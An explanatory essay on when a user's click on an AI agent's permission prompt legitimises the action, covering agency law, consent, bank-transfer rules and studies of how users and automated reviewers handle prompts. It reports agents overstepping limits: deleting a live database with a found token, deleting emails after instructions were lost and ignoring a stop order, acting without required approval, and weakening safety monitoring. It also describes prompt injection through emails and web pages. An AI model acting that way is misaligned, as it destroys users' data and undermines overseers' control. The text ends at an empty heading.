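# When a User's Approval Makes an AI Agent's Risky Action Legitimate

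## What a user does when approving an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that carries out tasks through actions such as paying a bill, deleting a file or sending a message. Because some of these actions cost money or are hard to reverse, many agents pause mid-task to display a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow or deny one action. If the user clicks to allow it, the agent continues, and there is a record that a person approved the action.

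People rely heavily on that record when something goes wrong, and it is not obvious that they should. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked when one person's consent makes another's act rightful, including whether the person knew what she was agreeing to and whether she could have refused. Those questions apply to agents too, but in an unusual setting, where the request comes from software, is a few words long and may be one of dozens in an afternoon.

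### How an instruction becomes an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model puts the user's request into a block of text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular details. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the tool, even when the tool makes a payment or deletes something. The software adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

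A permission check happens after the model makes a tool call and before the call runs. If permission is denied, the task usually continues. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the refusal goes back to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's documentation. So the user is usually approving a step the model chose, rather than her own instruction. She may have given that instruction many steps earlier, and the model's choice reflects everything it has read since.

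*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. An email that the agent opens goes into the same text as the user's request, so a sentence in that email can change what the agent does next. An agent can also overreach, meaning go beyond what the user asked for, without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

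### Four ways of giving permission

The simplest arrangement is to ask the user to approve each action. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. The user sees the specific action she is deciding on, but the prompts constantly interrupt her, and in practice users approve nearly all of them.

A standing rule sets in advance whether an agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first, or may never take them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Many of these rules were very broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users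 inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can do almost anything the computer can do, so such a rule restricts the agent very little. When such a user's agent later destroys something, it is acting under a rule she wrote some time ago with another task in mind.

Under automated review, a second model allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and need no permission. In manual mode, the user would have been interrupted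 to answer a question about each of the other 720. The reviewing model instead approves 713 and rejects seven. After four of the rejections the agent finds a safer route, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

The reviewing model then has to judge what the user has consented to, which is harder than spotting danger. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive rationale cannot sway the verdict. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval typed into the conversation clears a block only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. In a test on 52 real cases of overreach, an early version of the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated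 something the user said earlier as permission.

The remaining option is to run with no checks. Both Claude Code and Codex offer such a mode, and Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Claude Code keeps a few protections even in this mode, including any "never" rule the user has written. Users can also combine these arrangements in a single session, such as automated review with one standing rule that requires a prompt for payments and another that forbids deletions.

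### From the user's words to an enforced rule

In every arrangement, a person's wishes have to become something a machine can check. Michael and Roesner examined how 21 proposed permission systems do this, mostly from academic papers from 2024 to 2026, and then tried five commercial agents.

The process begins with what the user expresses. In six of the 21 systems, she writes her policy in ordinary language. In five, she picks from fixed options such as "always", "once" or "never". In another five, she expresses no policy, and a model predicts one from her request and its context. Most of the others use security labels or more formal rules. The software then derives an internal rule. Nine systems can use the user's choice exactly as she made it; in the rest, a model usually guesses the rule or translates her words into one. Finally, the system enforces the rule. Twelve systems enforce at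 least some rules with ordinary code, which produces the same result every time, while others rely on a model's judgement or on code that a model has written. Only three ask the user to decide when the action comes up.

The user's meaning can change at any of these steps. Suppose a user writes "pay the supplier invoices due this week". One system might turn this into a rule that the payment tool may run until Friday. Another might let the tool pay only accounts already on file, and only up to the amount of each invoice. Both are fair readings, but only the narrower one would stop a payment to a new account, and only if the software actually compares the account numbers. A user who sees only her own sentence cannot tell which rule is in force. She may also be unable to change it, because only six of the 21 systems clearly let users alter or revoke a permission after giving it.

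The commercial agents, which Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026, relied much more on prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission governed, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permissions to set and used Gmail freely. Under the setting "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. The chatbot said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. The finding shows that an agent can act without the user's approval even when she has a setting on that requires it. They could not inspect the products' internals, and the products change quickly, so the finding may not apply to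 the current version.

### A bookkeeper's click

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to clear the supplier invoices due this week. After answering 41 routine prompts, she gets one that reads "Run payment batch?" and clicks "Allow once". The batch sends $18,400 to an account number that was changed that morning because of a fraudulent email. Her employer has removed the manual payment screen, so payments now go through the agent. The agent vendor's terms of service make the customer solely responsible for every approved action.

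The bookkeeper clicked the approval herself, paying suppliers is her job, and she meant to allow something. There are several disputes about how much follows from this, because people use approvals for three different purposes.

One thing a user does by approving an action is give the agent authority. In agency law, the principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts and who is bound by acts within the agent's authority. The scope of authority is the set of acts that the principal's words and conduct cover. Here the principal is the employer. The bookkeeper also acts on the employer's behalf, so she cannot give the software more authority than the employer has given her.

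An approval may also bind the user, or whoever she acts for, to other parties such as a bank, seller or supplier. Whether it does depends on assent, which is conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement, whatever the person privately thought. *Consent and Disagreement* (Bagchi, 2023) explains that contract law fixes obligations by the objective meaning of what the parties communicated, and so sets aside most facts about what either of them had in mind. For example, a bank that receives a payment order in the usual form can't know what the bookkeeper was thinking when she approved it.

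The vendor's terms also try to move the risk of loss to the customer, through a standard-form contract that the vendor drafted and offered without negotiation. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has a related defence. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, a plaintiff who voluntarily assumes the risk of harm from another's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover for that harm.

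In ordinary life, an approval can do some of these jobs without doing the others. The owner of a van who lets a mechanic take it for a test drive has authorised the drive. If the mechanic fills the tank on the owner's account, the owner may well owe the filling station. That doesn't mean he has agreed to pay for the damage if the mechanic carelessly drives into a wall. To conclude that, we would want evidence that he knew of the risk and took it on, or that he accepted terms to that effect. The vendor's clause requires no such evidence. Once the bookkeeper has approved an action, her employer bears the loss whether or not she knew of the risk.

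### What makes consent valid

A user's click can change someone's rights. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 2009) describes this power as seemingly magical, since a mere nod can remove a barrier to what other people may do. The usual explanation is that people have rights over their bodies and property, which give others duties not to interfere, and that consent can waive those rights. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives such a right, so that a dentist may pull a tooth or a broker may sell a client's shares. The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* expresses the same idea, that no legal injury is done to a person who consents. A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* adds, as a reason for this rule, that being able to let others across her boundaries gives a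 person more freedom and lets her enter into dealings that benefit both sides.

Waiving a right differs slightly from assenting. In Bagchi's example, a person who lets someone park in her garage both agrees to the proposal and gives up her right to keep the car out. If she merely agrees with someone's summary of events, she assents but may have no right to give up. Responding to an approval prompt can involve either, which is one reason the same click supports such different claims.

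The conditions for valid consent are fairly similar across fields. The Georgia Code's *Effect of Consent* (2020), which dates from 1863, provides that there is generally no tort against a person who consents, if the consent is free, not obtained by fraud and the act of a sound mind. Accounts of consent usually list capacity, voluntariness and knowledge as conditions, and add that consent covers only what the person agreed to.

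A working adult's capacity is seldom in doubt. Bromwich and Millum's *The Separate Grounds of Competence* treats capacity as what separates people who can waive their own claims from people for whom others may make certain decisions. A choice is voluntary only if it is free of other people's illegitimate control, and the missing payment screen raises the question of whether this one was.

The theories disagree about how much a person must know to consent. Bagchi holds that people should take more care in consenting when more is at stake. Lending a neighbour a rake takes little thought, but a person should think hard before making an agreement that could put her home at risk. A person can formally consent with no idea of what she is agreeing to, as with a blank check, but we would rarely treat that consent as meaningful. Bagchi also recognizes that a standard can be too strict, because people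 are often careless, and few could rely on anyone's consent if carelessness always cancelled it.

Millum and Bromwich ask for less. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The last requirement is difficult to specify. In their example, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy, imagining the thin needle used for a blood test. The biopsy needle is much larger, and he would have refused had he known. They conclude that context limits what the words cover. Requiring both parties to picture the same thing would be too strict, since hardly any communication would succeed, but it would be too loose to accept any object that falls under the word, because a gramophone needle is also a needle.

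The bookkeeper knew that she was giving permission and how to refuse it, but it is unclear what she permitted. In an office that is paying supplier invoices, "Run payment batch?" plausibly covers any payment to a supplier, including one she had forgotten. A payment to a thief looks more like the gramophone needle. The vendor could reply that she approved everything in the batch, including the account numbers, much as Vincent signed a form without looking at the equipment. But unlike Vincent's form, which described the needle accurately, her prompt didn't include any accounts or amounts.

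Even if Vincent's consent was defective, the doctor plausibly did nothing wrong, since she had no reason to suspect his mistake. The 2019 draft likewise lists apparent consent, roughly a reasonable belief that the other person consents, among the grounds that rule out liability. Whether the vendor can make the same argument depends on what it had reason to know about how its customers read a three-word prompt.

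Consent is limited in who may act, what they may do and when. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not let anyone else do it, nor has she agreed to a hug. Bagchi notes that permission to borrow a bicycle normally ends with the occasion, while some promises are meant to last whatever happens. "Allow once" is like the bicycle permission. A standing rule is meant to last, like those promises, and it shares their problem, since the user could not foresee everything it would later permit. But treating all such consent as expired would deprive her of a useful power to settle things in advance.

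When consent to a contract or a transfer fails one of these conditions, the transaction may be void or voidable. A void transaction never had legal effect, so nobody has to undo it. A voidable one is binding until the wronged party chooses to set it aside. She may prefer to keep it, and she can lose the right to set it aside by waiting too long or by accepting the benefits after she learns the truth. Someone who buys goods in good faith from a swindler can often keep them if the swindler's title was voidable and the victim had not yet acted, but generally not if it was void. If the approval in the bookkeeper's case were void, the vendor would never have had one to rely on. If it were voidable, it would stand until the bookkeeper's employer objected, so it would matter how quickly someone noticed the $18,400 and what the business did next.

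## Which actions a user's instructions cover

The instructions that give an agent its authority are usually vaguer than the actions it takes. "Clear the supplier invoices due this week" doesn't mention account numbers, and "clean up old branches" doesn't mention which computer. People have long given instructions like these to employees, brokers and lawyers, so courts have a lot of practice deciding what they cover. US courts rely heavily on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the official text of its main rules. The rules were written for people and companies, and scholars dispute how well they fit software, but they are still a good place to start because they separate several questions that a record of approvals combines.

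### Express and implied authority

A human agent has actual authority to do something if, when she does it, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to, based on what the principal has communicated to her. A wish the principal kept to himself doesn't limit her authority. A sincere belief doesn't give her authority if no reasonable person would have shared it.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority, which covers whatever is "necessary or incidental" to doing it. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country for its owner may buy gasoline on the owner's account but may not sell the owner's home.

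Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, if an agent knows what the principal means by an unclear phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, she must read the phrase as a reasonable person in her position would, given the circumstances she has notice of and her duty of loyalty. For example, if an assistant knows that her employer means "archive it" when he says "get rid of it", the phrase doesn't authorize her to delete anything.

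Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority to the familiar computer science problem that no designer can list every constraint on a goal. In their example, a principal wants a document delivered overnight, before 10 a.m., for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. A human agent who picks UPS because of recent trouble with the mail has probably stayed within her authority, even though UPS costs more. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

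Implied authority is weakest when a side step has serious consequences of its own. *Bank of America v. Copley Qu-Wayne Associates* quotes a 1961 Supreme Court of Ohio decision about an agent authorized to borrow money. That authority may let the agent sign the usual loan documents, but it doesn't by itself let him sign a warrant to confess judgment, which allows the lender to obtain a court judgment without a trial. Open Casebook describes a later case in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form had no authority to do so. Both steps arose during a legitimate task and gave up the principal's right to go to court. An AI agent often faces steps like these, such as accepting a website's terms to make a purchase.

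The same reasoning limits what an AI agent may do with a user's login. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, argues that courts should presume that an AI agent doing a user's task carries her access rights, but only for that task and acts incidental to it. Even if a user is entitled to delete every file in her account, it doesn't follow that an agent she has asked to find one file may delete any.

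Some instructions are too open-ended for this kind of gap-filling. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) discusses a request to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, without specifying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent given this request has discretion, but she must use it in the principal's interest and may sometimes have to ask what he wants. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. That would help agents stay within their authority, but each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

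### Earlier approvals and silence

A principal can widen an agent's authority by not objecting to what the agent does. *Ratification*, by DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (principal drafter), quotes a Restatement comment that it is relevant whether the principal knew of similar actions in the past and went along with them. In *Bronson's v. Chappell* (1871), the US Supreme Court explained that a person who lets another act in his name without objecting must answer for those acts as if he had formally authorised them. Under the Restatement's test, which a Texas court applied in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, silence counts as consent only if a reasonable person would have spoken up to stop others from inferring it.

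Deciding how much a series of small approvals covers is harder. In *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc* (Arkansas Court of Appeals, 1995), Benny Turner, a promoter who worked for a restaurant company, regularly charged tickets and advertisements to its account at a print shop. The largest order on the account had been $140. Turner then ordered $23,000 worth of programmes for a music festival that his boss was helping to run, and asked whether he could charge them to "our account". The festival lost money and the company refused to pay.

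The majority upheld the trial judge's finding that Turner had authority. Judge Robbins thought that finding clearly wrong, since all of Turner's earlier orders had been for the restaurant and none had been nearly as large. He still voted against the company, because its chief executive had learned of the charge and gone ahead with selling the programmes. On the question of authority, Robbins's approach seems the better guide to permission prompts. A user who has approved forty edits to a draft has shown that she is happy with edits, but very little about whether she wants it published.

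Under the Restatement, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. With a few exceptions, the principal can also revoke it at any time by telling the agent, whatever they agreed earlier. A standing rule can outlast the authority behind it. If a user once allowed every Python command, the software will apply her rule until she deletes it, whereas a human assistant with the same permission would have to notice that the work had changed.

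### What outsiders may assume

Apparent authority protects the people an agent deals with. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. It can bind a principal who never gave permission or who has withdrawn it. For example, a supplier who hasn't heard that a company fired its buyer may be able to hold the company to the buyer's next order.

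The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent authority can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. In an opinion from the Delaware Courts, the judges faulted a trial court for focusing on what an individual borrower had told a lender instead of what the corporations he claimed to represent had done. In the New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park after a third party had signed a waiver on the parent's behalf. The park argued that it could rely on that person's apparent authority, but the court refused to accept this as a matter of law.

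An AI agent's statement that its user has approved an order is therefore weak evidence. The user's conduct may be much stronger evidence, because she has connected the agent to her email, her shopping account or her bank, and an outsider sees only her name and credentials. An outsider who has doubts must still check. In the Arkansas case, the print shop's manager had told the sales clerk to confirm the order with Turner's boss, but the clerk apparently never did. Robbins thought the shop had been negligent and couldn't claim it had reasonably relied on appearances.

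### Approving an act afterwards

Ratification is a principal's approval of something an agent has already done without authority. It has the same effect as authority given beforehand. Answering a permission prompt isn't ratification, because the prompt comes before the action. But when an AI agent works without checks and then reports what it has done, a user who keeps the result may be ratifying steps she never saw.

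The main safeguard is that a principal must generally know what she is ratifying. Under the Restatement, ratification doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of material facts, unless she knew she lacked the information and ratified anyway. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve the acts with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

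The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) shows how the exception works. Click Media paid others, including AC Referral, to find potential borrowers. AC Referral sent text messages that violated federal telemarketing law. Flemming Kristensen, who received one, argued that Click Media had ratified the messages by accepting the benefit without investigating. The court disagreed because Click Media didn't know the messages were unlawful, and knowing that an agent is doing ordinary marketing wouldn't lead a reasonable person to look further. The court contrasted this with a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

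Much will depend on what an AI agent's report contains. "Fixed a credentials problem" resembles Click Media's ordinary marketing, while "Deleted a storage volume to fix a credentials problem" is closer to the chandelier. A user who reads the second report and does nothing is in a weaker position than one who reads only the first.

DeMott adds that a principal can authorise an agent's future work in general terms, but ratifying an unauthorised act requires approval that identifies the act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, an attorney settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so. The court held that this was unclear without further investigation, since nothing the client had signed indicated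 that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement. By the same logic, a user who accepts an AI agent's finished work hasn't necessarily approved how the agent did it.

Under the Restatement, a human agent who wants consent to an otherwise disloyal act, such as taking a commission from the seller, must first tell the principal all the material facts she knows or should know, unless he already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the work. Few permission prompts would meet this standard, which is the closest the Restatement comes to a rule about them.

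### Tool or agent?

Formally, none of these rules applies to an AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees to have the other act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software isn't a person and can't consent. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He also reports an apparent consensus that AI agents aren't legal agents. But he notes that the words "at present" leave room for change, that the comment cites only one article, and that several scholars reject its position.

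Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, holds something like the tool view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This is reasonable up to a point, but taken literally it makes the scope of an instruction irrelevant, since a hammer can't exceed its instructions. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent has to choose among several ways of carrying out an instruction, so lawyers borrow from agency law to decide what the instruction covered.

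Applying agency law to AI agents creates a liability problem. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Under that rule, the user wouldn't be liable in the very cases where an AI agent behaves most unexpectedly. The software can't pay for the damage, whereas in the overnight-mail example a person could cover the extra $50.

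The company that supplies the AI agent is one candidate for that role. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a customer could be the principal and the provider her legal agent, with the liability that follows. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, reaches a similar result for some services, such as a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch its clients' books. It rejects the idea that the software could be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to help. A subagent must be personally accountable to the principal and put her interests first, whereas an AI agent has no assets and follows its developer's instructions over its user's. But the paper finds no agency relationship when a tool such as the coding program Cursor updates a user's blog under her own name. If that is right, a provider's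 responsibility could depend on whose name the software uses, which seems a weak basis for assigning liability.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work well for AI agents. Users can't discipline an AI agent with bonuses or fines, and they may be unable to monitor one that works very fast and in ways they don't understand. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use them.

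Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have more confidence in existing engineering. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argue against applying its rules directly to software. Part of their solution is the API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another. An API accepts only the requests its owner has provided for, so it can block acts that a human agent could only promise not to commit. They also rely on training, which they think should cover loyalty as well as harmlessness. In an example from their earlier paper, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The price is within the user's limit, and she may never learn of the other offer.

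Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law can't deal with the companies in that example. Lee calls developers an AI agent's "shadow principals" because they have a persistent and largely hidden influence on it while it supposedly acts for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had applied the phrase a few months earlier to developers, platforms and advertisers. Lee proposes keeping agency law and adapting its existing tools. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* more specifically proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

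Lee's point matters for scope as well as loyalty. A user writes the instruction, but the vendor writes most of the rules the software uses to interpret it, including which acts need an approval prompt and which earlier remarks count as permission. When the Claude chatbot inferred permission to create an email draft, the user had no part in designing the process behind that inference. Desai and Riedl could reply that an API limit applies however the software interprets the instruction. Such a limit works well for acts that someone can describe in advance, such as deleting a database, but less well for deciding what a user meant by "clean up".

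### Three cases of overreach

In late April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, a consultant writing second-hand, the agent ran into a credentials problem and found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and neither the agent nor the cloud platform asked anyone to confirm.

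PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which it broke. Even without them, it would be hard to find implied authority for the deletion. Solving a credentials problem may be incidental to a coding task, but destroying a storage volume with someone else's token is a drastic step, like the warrant to confess judgment. Actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. The best argument for authority here is that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but leaving a token in an unrelated file doesn't communicate permission to use it.

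The cloud provider's position is different because it received a valid token that PocketOS had obtained for its own use. The provider could argue that it reasonably believed the deletion was PocketOS's own act. The deletion could therefore count as PocketOS's act in its dealings with the provider, even if it was unauthorised as between PocketOS and whoever is responsible for the agent.

In the second case, the user had set an explicit limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. She used her phone to tell the agent to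 stop, but it continued until she reached her computer.

Yue's instructions about deletion were explicit. Her good experience with the test inbox didn't give the agent more authority, since that arrangement had always required her to confirm. It is harder to decide whether to judge the deletions by the text the model had in front of it when it acted or by everything Yue had told the product. They may seem a reasonable reading of the task by the first standard, but plainly not by the second. The second is fairer, because a human assistant who forgets an instruction has still had notice of it, and Yue couldn't have known which of her sentences the software had dropped. Even if the agent still had some authority to delete, her messages from the phone would have ended it, because a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

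In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Under agency law, that reading is fairly clearly wrong. The principal's control over the agent is part of the definition of agency, and monitoring is one way she exercises it. An instruction to finish a task can't reasonably imply permission to reduce her control over how the agent does it. OpenAI's silence could have widened the agents' authority only if it had known of similar changes and not objected.

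### When access counts as authority

Lawmakers have already set rules, different for consumers and businesses, on who bears the loss when someone with access to a bank account does more than the account holder authorized.

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer whose card is stolen is liable for at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and generally at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days.

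An exception applies when the consumer gave someone her card, code or other means of access. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that she no longer allows them. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority she gave. If a woman lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, the bank doesn't have to refund the extra $450, even though she never authorised him to take it.

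A consumer who gives an AI agent her bank password would probably fare no better. If the agent is a tool, she made its transfers herself, and if the vendor counts as the person who made them, she gave the vendor access. A consumer does better when a thief tricks her into revealing the password, because the commentary treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud as unauthorised. It is unclear what should happen when a thief plants instructions in a web page that a consumer's agent reads, because he used fraud to direct the software that holds the password but never obtained the password himself.

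Business payments usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted. Under section 4A-202, a payment order (an instruction to a bank to pay someone) counts as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is otherwise bound by it under agency law, which covers actual authority, apparent authority and ratification. An unauthorised order can also bind the customer if the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, such as a code or a call-back. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must have followed it in good faith, along with any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept. Under section 4A-203, the customer is not bound by such an order if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems.

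Both sets of rules tend to leave the loss with the person who chose whom to trust. There is a reasonable case for this, since a bank can't see what a woman told her brother or what a company told its staff. The drawback is that access can matter more than instructions, much as it did at PocketOS. A consumer's main protection is to tell the bank to stop accepting someone's transfers. A business can do more in advance, since the bank must respect its written restrictions. Neither rule requires the bank to show that anyone understood the particular payment.

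The bookkeeper was paying from a business account, so section 4A-202 applies. Between her employer and its bank, the employer will very likely bear the $18,400 loss. Her job was to send payment orders to suppliers, she reasonably thought she was paying one, and the bank had no reason to think otherwise. If her authority were in doubt, an agreed security procedure would probably settle the matter in the bank's favour. A written instruction to pay only listed accounts might have prevented the loss.

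Her employer has a better argument against the vendor. An instruction to clear supplier invoices doesn't expressly cover paying a new account, and a human clerk who saw that the account number had changed that morning would have had good reason to phone the supplier first. The 41 earlier approvals were for routine steps, so they add little to the vendor's case. The vendor could compare her to the chandelier buyer, since she knew that the prompt showed no account numbers and approved it anyway. But paying suppliers in a week when invoices fall due is as ordinary as Click Media's marketing, and nothing in the prompt "Run payment batch?" suggested that an account had changed.

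## How closely people read permission prompts

A user can give an agent authority without reading the prompt, but ratification and valid consent both depend partly on what she knew. A record of approvals is much better evidence of what a user knew if people usually read prompts before they click.

### Approval rates

Most of the data comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. It said the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point run the agent without checks or told it to stop asking about a shell command.

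Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. It points out that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that users are willing to say no, but we would expect them to reject more plans than prompts even if they read both equally carefully. A user may reject a plan just because she would like the work done another way, whereas a prompt concerns a single command that usually has nothing wrong with it.

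Rejecting a plan also doesn't show that the user is exercising much independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. They made several choices between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, without the analysts' knowledge. On the analytical choices, they went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, adds that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, while only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts weren't making mistakes, since both options were reasonable, but people can engage with a proposal in detail and still choose whatever the agent favors.

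### A test with one dangerous command

An approval rate can't show what users would do if a prompt were dangerous, so Anthropic tested this. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

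The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 (89%). The review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the review allowed. If either could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943 together, hardly more than the review alone.

People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts (about 5%) than early in a session (about 17%). The automated review's rate stayed the same.

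With this many testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than a couple of percentage points through chance. It is harder to know how well the figure describes people doing their own work. Testers have less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake, and they may assume that nothing in a test environment can do real harm. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual.

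Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, we can't tell from the study whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everybody notices about one danger in seven. The difference matters when deciding how much to rely on a particular user's approval. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the beginning. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous command was random.

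The comparison with automated review is also limited because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The dangerous commands were meant to be clear cases, but when the software missed real overreach earlier, it had often misjudged what the user had agreed to.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the article announcing that automated review would become the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but noted that automated review still let through 11% of the commands. Even if the result contained a large error in Anthropic's favor, there would still be a wide gap between human and automated review. The finding that most people approved a clearly dangerous command also doesn't depend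 on how well the software did.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence comes from real work, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may be doing riskier work. The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

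### Earlier research on warnings and permissions

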